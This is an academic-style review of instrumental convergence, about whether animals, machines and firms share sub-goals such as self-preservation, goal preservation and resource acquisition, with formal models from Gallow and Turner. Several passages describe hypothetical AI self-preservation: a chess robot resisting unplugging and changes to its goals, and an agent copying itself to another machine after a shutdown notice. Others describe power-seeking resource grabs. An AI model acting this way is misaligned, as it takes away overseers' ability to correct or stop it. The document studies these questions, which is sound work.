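# Instrumental convergence in non-human minds: do animals, machines and other agents share sub-goals?

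## What does it mean to say that very different minds share sub-goals?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while a sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is something it pursues only as a means to another goal. The thesis comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, where it supports the worry that a machine built for a harmless purpose might still resist shutdown. But it covers intelligent agents in general, and one of the people who proposed it explicitly applied it to animals and companies.

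Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister in another city. She wants the visit for its own sake, but she wants a train ticket only as a way to get there, and would stop wanting it if her sister offered to fetch her. To buy the ticket she needs money, which is a further sub-goal. Her neighbour has no sister and wants to restore an old motorcycle. They share no final goal, yet both want money, because it buys both train tickets and carburettors. An observer who knew nothing of their plans could still guess that both would prefer more money to less. The instrumental convergence thesis extends this kind of guess to minds that may not share a species or a kind of body.

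### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), denies that the second claim follows from the first. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim about power but concludes that it may be of little use for prediction.

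Bostrom names five such sub-goals, beginning with self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by staying around, so it has a reason to do so even if it places no value on its own survival.

Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, means acting to keep one's final goals unchanged. An agent that later acquires different goals will work for those instead, which is a loss by the standard of its current goals. Bostrom thinks this matters more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Agents do sometimes have reason to change their final goals. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal because others will deal only with agents that verifiably have it. People also decide to have a child expecting to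 come to value the child for its own sake.

The third item, cognitive enhancement, is based on the idea that better reasoning leads to better decisions. But reasoning uses resources, and an agent with good expert advice may not need to do much of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

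The next sub-goal is technology, in the broad sense of more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. The efficiency has to benefit the agent itself, however. Handloom weavers may have had sound instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, since the new looms made their skills worthless.

The last sub-goal is acquiring resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project, and even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire more of them than one would expect. An agent whose goal is to make thirty-two paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made thirty-two, if it had no better use for them. An agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find them worth the effort.

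The list has exceptions that make it less universal than it looks in short summaries. Most of them concern the agent's surroundings, such as whether advisers are available, what technology exists and who else is competing.

Bostrom pairs this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he argues that this skill does not determine what the ends are. A very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi. He allows for some limits, since a very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that such combinations are possible, and leaves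 open how hard any of them would be to build.

The orthogonality thesis rules out the easiest way to predict an unfamiliar mind, which is to assume that intelligent beings want what intelligent humans want. Instrumental convergence makes some prediction possible again, because someone who doesn't know an agent's final goals may still be able to infer what it will do to reach them. Bostrom expects these inferences to be more reliable for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to recognise what serves their goals. Instrumental convergence is informative only where final goals differ, since it would be no surprise for minds with the same final goals to share sub-goals too.

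### Omohundro's drives, from chess robots to animals

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In his talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) pointed out that all computation and physical work use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). For almost any goal, more of these is better. He then considered a rational agent in the economist's sense, which scores each possible outcome by how much the agent values it, weights the scores by probability, and picks the action with the highest weighted total. Such an agent will look after its resources whatever it values.

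Omohundro's standard example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose one goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal gives the robot reasons to pursue sub-goals that its designer did not put in. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It would play less chess if it also cared about checkers, so it has a reason to resist its owner's attempts to make it care. It also has a reason to acquire money, which would pay for chess books and tutors, and extra computers, which would deepen its search.

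The argument doesn't depend on the robot being a machine. Omohundro (2012) accordingly wrote in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* that the same drives appear in rational animals, humans, corporations and political groups with simplistic goals. Two sets of slides from his talks repeat the point. One lists humans, corporations, animals and political groups under the remark "Nothing special about AI here", and the other, *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, lists animals, humans, corporations and countries.

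The sentence from 2012 contains two conditions, rationality and simplistic goals, and few animals obviously meet the first. Full rationality takes more computation than any real creature can perform, so Omohundro turns to limited minds that some other process has shaped for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape companies to make profits, and researchers shape AI systems to behave as the researchers want. He holds that such minds show the drives almost as strongly as perfectly rational ones, and he includes even insects that evade predators with a pre-programmed response.

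An insect with a fixed response has not derived anything from a goal. Omohundro illustrated the difference in his 2007 talk with a male bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival, and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Driving off rivals had served the bird's ancestors well, but they had never encountered bumpers. Omohundro concluded that evolution produces rational behaviour only in situations that actually occur, whereas a self-improving machine would search for its own weaknesses ahead of time.

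The word "drive" adds to the difficulty, because it suggests hunger or fear. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which doesn't require any feeling. An agent can act against a drive if its goals require it, but it loses resources or opportunities by doing so. Bostrom avoided the word because of what it suggests, and gave the example of filing a tax return. People with very different aims all file one, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to fill in the form. Hunger is different because a person feels it whether or not eating serves some further plan. The tax example also shows that a shared sub-goal can depend on local conditions, since people have no reason to file where there is no tax authority.

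### Selected, learned and reasoned behaviour

The bird at the bumper and the robot at its plug both act in defence of something, but their behaviour has different origins. An act is selected if natural selection built it in, learned if training or experience instilled it, and reasoned if the agent worked out that it serves a goal. These categories follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's division of creatures into kinds, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) reviews and revises in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Dennett's Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also adapt within their lifetimes, by repeating what brought good results and dropping what did not. Popperian creatures can try out an action internally and discard it before it does them any harm. Godfrey-Smith treats such categories as nested, so one animal can belong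 to several. Likewise, one agent's behaviour can have all three origins, as a person's reflexes, habits and plans do.

All kinds of agents avoid destruction, and moths are a well-studied case. *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth* describes how moths that can hear turn away from faint, infrequent bat calls, but loop, zigzag or drop to the ground when the calls are loud and rapid. According to *Adaptive auditory risk assessment in the dogbane tiger moth*, predation by bats almost certainly shaped the ears, and each ear of a noctuid moth contains only two auditory cells. Moths of another family have one cell per ear. Moths released six metres from a group of feeding bats escape attack 45% of the time whatever their family, according to *Discrepancies in the spiking threshold and frequency sensitivity of nocturnal moths*. The paper describes the moth as judging its distance from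 the bat, but only "in anthropomorphic terms".

Moths can dive to escape even when no bat is present. *Light-emitting diode street lights reduce last-ditch evasive manoeuvres by moths* reports an experiment in which researchers played bat calls through a loudspeaker to moths flying near street lamps. The moths made fewer last-ditch manoeuvres under LED light. A bat is presumably no less deadly under a lamp, so the effect of the light fits a triggered response much better than a plan to stay alive. The moths' response to a recording is weaker evidence, because a recording might fool a person too, at least once.

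A dog that stops at the kerb also avoids destruction. Its owner gave it a piece of sausage each time it stopped and nothing when it walked on, until stopping became a habit. The dog stops because of those rewards, and the danger of cars explains only why the owner trained it. The owner could have used the same sausage to teach it to run into the road. The dog will also keep stopping for a while on a street with no cars, unless it understands more about traffic than its training required.

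A historian halfway through a ten-year book hears that the river will flood her street tonight. She has never seen a flood, and nobody has ever rewarded her for leaving one. She drives to high ground because she cannot finish the book if she drowns. The thesis describes this kind of behavior, though few human cases are so simple. The historian is also afraid, and would be even if she had no book to write. Bostrom notes that people usually seem to value their own survival for its own sake as well as for what it allows them to do.

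The hardest case is an AI agent, an AI system that takes many steps on its own to complete a task. In the middle of a long programming job, an agent might find a notice that its operator will shut it down within the hour, and copy itself to another machine. It may have reasoned, as Omohundro's chess robot does, that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. Or it may have learned the behavior in training, either from text full of people and fictional machines that flee death, or because training rewarded finished tasks and agents that kept running finished more of them. Both explanations fit the copying equally well, but they predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the operator adds that a second agent will complete the job just as well, an agent that cared only about the job no longer has a reason to escape, while one with a learned habit of escaping may still do so.

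Only reasoned behaviour is evidence for the thesis as Bostrom stated it, because his prediction depends on the agent recognising what serves its goals. A moth's dive shows instead that lineages of moths that failed to dive left fewer descendants. Counting every self-protecting creature as a case of instrumental convergence would make the thesis seem confirmed everywhere, but would teach us very little about how a new kind of mind would behave. Self-protection that evolved or was learned can still be as vigorous as the reasoned kind, and as dangerous to anyone in the way.

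### Intelligence or environment

One explanation for why very different minds would share sub-goals is that intelligence itself leads to them. Omohundro made the strongest version of this claim. He argued that whatever design an AI starts from, self-improvement will remove the flaws that waste its resources, and all such systems will end up close to the rational agent of economic theory. A mind's origin would then no longer affect its sub-goals. Bostrom's version is weaker, since it requires only that intelligent agents tend to notice what helps them.

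The rival answer is that shared sub-goals come from environments, both those that shaped an agent in the past and the one it faces now, with its options, drawbacks, dangers and other agents. Heylighen (2026) argues for the role of past environments in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, and they had to compete for scarce resources, so natural selection gave them an urge to survive and, in many social species, to dominate, meaning to win priority over others by force, threat or rank. Bostrom, too, expects evolved extraterrestrials to care about food and injury in a way that an AI need not. Language models, by contrast, are selected by their makers and users for usefulness, and if the power fails, the program stops without taking any step to restore it.

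Heylighen also rejects both of Bostrom's theses for language models. He argues that these models learn facts and values together from human writing, so their intelligence is not independent of human ends. A model asked to plan a paperclip factory proposes steps that people would find plausible, which do not include feeding human bodies into the machinery. He rejects convergence because a goal such as removing every possible obstacle would require an endless search through threats such as termites, sunspots and software bugs, which no physical computer could complete.

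That last argument works better against an agent that tries to foresee everything than against one that notices a single immediate obstacle, such as a shutdown notice. The argument from usefulness also has a gap. Users want agents that finish long tasks, and an agent has to keep running to finish them, so selection for usefulness could itself favour some forms of self-preservation, even without predators or hunger.

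The two answers lead to different predictions. If shared sub-goals come from intelligence, an AI agent with no ancestors or rivals should start to protect itself as it gets better at planning. If they come from environments, the agent's behavior should depend on its training and situation, and a more intelligent model in the same surroundings need not be more self-protective.

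## Do shared sub-goals follow from rationality alone?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow tested whether intelligence alone leads to shared sub-goals by using decision theory to work out how a rational agent with unknown final goals would choose. He found that rationality favours some kinds of choice over others, but that it doesn't favour most of the sub-goals on Bostrom's list. His proofs hold, so the dispute is about whether their assumptions fit any mind we are likely to meet.

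### Useful to have, or rational to pursue?

Gallow finds it plausible that some items on Bostrom's list would be useful to agents with many different goals, but he denies that agents will therefore probably pursue them. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. Extra resources might likewise help a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, but stopping to gather them would delay the milk.

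Thorstad makes a similar point about crime. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that fears of an AI catastrophe depend on the stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Very few of the people who want a monthly salary also want to rule the world.

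Some people answer that the downsides of acquiring things shrink as an agent becomes more intelligent. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small assumes something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify. This reply works for downsides such as boredom or guilt. But Gallow also counts the risk of failure among the reasons not to chase a fortune, and his reply works less well there because a more capable agent will fail less often whatever it wants.

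Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural reading of "promotes" is "makes success more likely", which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing is the wrong baseline. Suppose a job applicant will get the post as long as she does nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes her goal, but it can't give her a better chance than doing nothing does. Not doing the particular act fails as a baseline too. If an email to the head of department would secure the job, but she would otherwise send an equally effective one to the dean, then writing to the head doesn't raise her chances, even though it guarantees success.

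Sharadin's third candidate is the probability of success just before the agent acts. He imagines a lecturer whose chance of tenure is 95% if she publishes regularly, 75% if she publishes sporadically and almost nothing if she never publishes. She is conscientious and has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, so her overall chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing sporadically counts as a setback compared with that figure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

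To fix this, Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another particular act. The premise about resources is then incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Seizing resources may serve most goals better than doing nothing, but it will often serve them worse than pursuing the goal directly, as in the milk example. Sharadin concludes that no existing account of promotion supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion. Most goals could still favour acquiring resources given a definite list of alternatives, and Gallow's model starts with such a list.

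### An agent with random desires

Gallow calls his agent Sia. He starts from the different ways that things might turn out, which he calls worlds, and gives each world *W* a number, *D(W)*, for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Each act *A* makes some worlds more probable than others, and *P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)* is the probability of *W* if Sia does *A*. Like Omohundro's rational agent, Sia picks the act with the highest probability-weighted total, known as its expected utility:

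*EU(A)* = Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)* × *D(W)*

Since nobody knows what Sia wants, Gallow treats the numbers as random draws. He assumes that the draw for every world has the same average, that it is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that it is independent of the draws for other worlds.

The results depend on how much detail a world contains. Suppose Sia can reach a restaurant by bus or taxi. If a world specifies only whether Sia gets dinner, both acts can lead to the same world, and Gallow calls this a small-world decision. If a world also specifies the journey, dinner after a bus ride and dinner after a taxi ride are different worlds, and Sia may value them differently. This is a grand-world decision, in which the act is part of the outcome.

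The difference between small and grand worlds matters when, for example, Sia can either secure any outcome it likes for certain or take an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. In a small world, whatever Sia desires, the uncertain act is never better than every certain one, because Sia can secure the outcome it likes most. In a grand world, Sia might enjoy not knowing what comes next, and then the uncertain act could be best. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right setting for the thesis, because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what comes of it. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take the planet apart.

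In a grand world, infinitely many possible desires favour any given act. But the thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and Gallow's central result is that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is because, for any set of desires that favours the first act, there is an equally likely set, with every value reflected about the average, that favours the second by the same margin. So if Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone, knowing that Sia is rational doesn't help us predict which it will do.

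With three or more acts, the odds can differ. When an act could end in many ways, its expected utility averages over many random draws, and the good and bad ones tend to cancel out. Gallow shows that if all the draws come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>*(W)*²)

The spread is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5, for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option and also more often the worst, but Sia picks only the best, so acts that leave less to chance have an advantage. If one act has a certain outcome and two others have four equally likely outcomes each, Sia will choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's illustration, which uses three acts with different spreads, the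 figures are 38, 33 and 29%.

The tilt can never be very large in a one-off decision. In a grand world, each of three acts has at least a 25% chance of coming first, and each of four has at least a 12.5% chance. No act can have more than a 50% chance, because it must beat every rival and it beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow compares the effect to people's liking for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

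He also sees no reason to think that the items on Bostrom's list leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may well leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, even its survival may make the future harder to predict than its death would.

### More choices later

A further bias appears when decisions come one after another. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia must take the last one if it gets that far. An agent that looks ahead will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it has a nine in ten chance of waiting. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start will also tend to wait, because nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting.

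Gallow uses a game to show that an agent can keep its choices open without seeking power or even staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia that commits to a plan at the start will probably play.

The game proves that a bias towards further choices need not favour self-preservation, but it does so by making safety end all further choice. In most situations death does that, so the same bias would favour survival. Gallow accepts that the two can overlap in particular decisions, but objects that nobody can infer the overlap from rationality without knowing the decision.

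The last bias he finds is towards keeping one's present desires, the only item on Bostrom's list that he confirms. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

### Do random desires describe anyone?

When Gallow put a draft online, a critic objected that none of his examples contains an act like acquiring resources, which is meant to improve an agent's later options. Suppose an agent has time to make a million small changes to the world, or can first develop a technology that makes each later change larger. Under Gallow's symmetry result, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. But nearly all the best plans could begin with the technology, just as nine of the ten plans in the prize game begin with waiting. Gallow answered that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects here. More plans may start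 with the technology, but the technology may also make the results less predictable, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

The critic then suggested removing both biases, by making every result predictable and keeping the number of later options the same. The technology then has no advantage if, as Gallow assumes, the draw for one world carries no information about the draw for another. It can still have one if the agent values similar worlds similarly, because it extends the agent's reach to worlds that differ more. Suppose a traveller can walk to any of three neighbouring villages, or drive to any of three towns that are far apart. If she values each place independently at random, the towns are no more likely than the villages to include her favourite. But if the villages are so alike that she must like them all equally, they count as one option against three, and her favourite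 will be a town three times out of four.

Animals seem to value similar things similarly. The dog at the kerb presumably wants sausage from its owner's left hand about as much as from the right. In a grand world these are separate outcomes, and an agent with Gallow's random desires might crave one and loathe the other. Hardly anything could be an all-purpose means for such an agent, because a means is useful only to someone who wants the end more or less regardless of how it comes about. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that desires for similar outcomes are unrelated. It is weak evidence about animals, because their desires are not a random sample.

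Trained machines are not a random sample either. Gallow grants that an AI system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked from all possible desires, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. This is fair to his opponents, because they insist that an intelligent mind could want anything. They can instead propose a distribution of desires that evolution or training would produce, but any convergence they then find will rest partly on evolution or training, not on rationality alone.

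Tarsney also begins with randomly generated goals but gets a result more favorable to the thesis, perhaps partly because his agents care only about final outcomes, and different routes can lead to the same outcome. The power-seeking theorems, a set of proofs about agents in simplified environments, typically make the same assumption. Under this assumption, an option that leaves open everything another option does, and more, can never be worse. Tarsney shows that power, defined in several ways, is a convergent sub-goal to some degree, but also that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects better predictions for agents with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome.

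Even a real bias may be too weak to support any prediction. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a disadvantage to AI systems whatever their goals, concedes this to Gallow. Predicting behaviour requires knowing how strong an incentive is as well as which way it points.

### Goal preservation

The case for goal preservation is stronger than the case for anything else on Bostrom's list, and Gallow's model shows why. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. It can keep its desires or change them, and if it changes them it will choose *a*. If Sia cares only about the prize, half of its possible desires favour *a*, and with those it gets *a* whether or not it changes them. The other half favour *b*, and changing those would lose it the prize it prefers. So Sia sometimes has a reason to keep its desires and never has one to change them.

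Sia might also care about the change itself. It then compares three results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the values it places on these results are all drawn from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires in two cases out of three, because keeping them leaves two results to choose from and changing them leaves one, as in the prize game. Gallow expects the pattern to carry over to many other decisions, though not all. Real agents sometimes trade an old goal for some other benefit, as when an organisation changes its purpose to survive.

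In the usual informal illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some of them if he took it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) draws the strong general conclusion that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an act if it is intelligent enough to predict that the act would alter that function.

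Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is only about means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because it hasn't failed to take any required means while it has the goal, and afterwards it no longer has the goal that required them.

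One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's offer of cake on Tuesday. She never acts against a goal she has, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. Gandhi's refusal to take the pill seems more compelling, but his belief that murder is wrong may give him a reason to refuse. The thesis is supposed to cover agents with no moral beliefs, so it can't rely on that reason.

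The obvious objection is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday, when she still had the goal and did something that would defeat it. Southan, Ward and Semler agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails to achieve a goal it still has.

In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic responded with a variant of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is declining a step she knows is necessary. Her irrationality doesn't depend on whether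 she fails, just as a student who wants to pass an exam but refuses to study is already irrational, even if the university later cancels the exam. The argument seems a good answer to the timing problem, at least for agents that, like Marian, want their goals achieved.

The remaining disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Another critic imagined a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which can choose between two acts. Both produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the machine's goal to making cakes. The acts are equally good if the machine counts only the paperclips it is about to make, but if it counts all the paperclips it will make over its lifetime, it has a clear reason to avoid the act that changes its goal. Most writers on AI safety have the second kind of goal in mind, one that ranks whole futures by what the agent wants now. Southan defines a goal more loosely,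 as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an agent could intend something without minding that it will stop intending it.

Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He claims only that rationality doesn't forbid giving it up. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to do, so given this concession, most of it still holds for agents that care about the future in Marian's way. But one must first find out whether a given mind cares in that way, and human beings may be a poor guide. Southan points out that a person who gives up a goal may be worse off if pursuing it was good for her, which gives her a separate reason to keep it. A machine without well-being would not have this reason.

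## How much depends on the environment an agent is in?

Gallow found that if we assume only that an agent is rational and has random desires, we have little reason to expect it to preserve itself or seek resources. Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions by adding assumptions about the agent's environment, mainly about which actions keep other actions available.

### One outcome or three

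Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay active, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know what it wants, so we assign each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others and with every value equally likely. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one the machine values most. Three of the four require it to stay active, so it stays active with a probability of 3/4, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The example also assumes that the machine doesn't care how it reaches an outcome, which Gallow would count against the example.

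Staying active usually has a price, in fuel, effort or danger. Call the price *c*, on the same scale as the values. If the best of the three open outcomes is worth *m*, the machine prefers it to shutdown with probability *m* − *c*, or never if the price is higher than *m*. Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives the probability that it stays active:

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

This is about 50% when *c* is 0.25 and 27% when *c* is 0.5. The same calculation works for other numbers of open outcomes:

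| Outcomes open to an active machine | No price | Price 0.25 | Price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% | 40% |

The machine chooses perfectly in every cell of the table, so the differences come entirely from its surroundings. But how well a machine chooses also matters. A machine that chose by tossing a coin would stay active half the time, whatever the penalty for staying active. With three open outcomes, a perfect chooser stays active more often than the coin-tosser when there is no penalty, and less often when the penalty is 0.5. Better reasoning strengthens whichever tendency the environment favours, which can be a tendency towards shutdown.

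Bostrom's thesis allows for the environment to matter, since it covers "a wide range of situations" and not every situation. Several of his reservations concern circumstances that make a sub-goal less useful or harder to pursue. Adopting new technology takes resources, including those needed to learn to use it and fit it to what the agent already has. If rivals have already secured all the resources within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere left to expand. Even an agent with no rivals might avoid a technology that could help rebels if its rule became unstable.

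He expects resources to become far easier to acquire for a very advanced agent. Once it can build a spaceship that copies itself, a single launch could start the settlement of much of the universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still gain, because it could use the resources for defences or for computers to plan the planet's affairs. His prediction of unlimited expansion therefore depends on travel being easy and space being empty, as well as on the agent's intelligence.

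### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known proofs. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A Markov decision process is a simplified world of separate states, like positions on a game board. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total reward.

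The rewards play the part of the agent's final goal. Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed, let the rewards vary, and work out which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as the average of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate, *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, leaves only what it can still influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. If rewards are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect the same reward forever and that reward is 1/2 on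 average. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

In the paper's main illustration, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and cannot come back. Each room contains two positions beyond its entrance. The agent can settle in either position on the right but in only one on the left, because it has to leave the other as soon as it arrives. Everything it can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, which also offers options that the left does not.

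The theorems require this kind of symmetry, in which one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another. If an assignment of rewards makes going left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right better. Each assignment that favours going left can therefore be paired with one that favours going right. Some assignments that favour going right have no such partner. Turner and colleagues conclude that, among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour going right as going left.

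Few realistic environments match up so neatly at every step. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. What the agent passes through on the way doesn't affect that average, so only the places and loops where it could end up need to match. They apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left leads to death and a frozen "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible loops. Most assignments of rewards favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the game's real scoring.

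The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever on any one spot in a room, though it may still cross that spot on its way somewhere else. Shutdown is different in the model because the agent can't leave it. A shutdown from which the agent expected to be restarted would be a different case.

The result also depends on patience. If the agent cares only about its next reward, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to go left as right, because it sees one state on each side. An action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal, so the theorems don't reduce to the truism that power is worth having. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal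 two times out of three. Power is an average across goals, so a state can have high power if it is excellent for a few goals but slightly worse than the alternative for most.

The theorem's method of counting goals runs into a difficulty when staying active uses resources. An agent that averages its reward over unlimited time ignores any one-time loss, but a continuing loss, such as fuel use, would lower the reward of every active state. The theorem counts every way of assigning the rewards, including those that move the fuel penalty from an active state to shutdown. These count as much as the rest, even if no real machine could face them. The proof can therefore be correct for an environment in which most of the goals that anyone would actually give the agent favour shutdown.

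### When resources are worth taking

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modeled resources directly. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the final state of each one. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there, and its actions can use up resources or produce more than they use.

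They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it preserves the resources it is given and produces something extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose the agent doesn't care at all what happens in some region where a cheap lunch is available. If the plan needs only resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere, and its output would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, then every optimal strategy exploits the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that the region's condition could make to the agent.

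Their example is a universe in which each region is a string of symbols. A 0 or a 1 is an orderly bit, and an X is a spent one. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it cares more about some regions than others. If it is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain enough 0s to improve, it burns everything there except perhaps a single bit. If it cares about the region even slightly, it still won't leave two 0s alone, because it can burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Either way, the agent would alter the region against the wishes of anyone who lived there and liked it as it was.

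Whether an agent strips a region it is indifferent to depends on how much energy it would gain compared with how much it would use. If extracting the energy took as much as it released, the agent would have no reason to touch the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their argument depends on this comparison. They reject the suggestion that a powerful machine would leave humanity alone because space contains so much energy. They argue that energy elsewhere is irrelevant because the machine would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more energy than it yielded. They think this unlikely, since a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

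In one model, an agent trades only as long as trading brings it more than taking would, so intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent will prefer to trade. How long it keeps trading depends on how strong it is compared with its trading partners. An agent among equals might cooperate indefinitely, while another with the same goals would stop once it could seize what it wanted.

In this model extra resources can never do harm. Nobody taxes a hoard or attacks its owner unless the modeller writes that into how a region responds. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so it can't be damaged. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they could represent its death only awkwardly, for example with a rule that its actions stop having any effect in certain states. Their conclusion mentions self-preservation, but their proof is about resources.

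### Counting what an agent can reach

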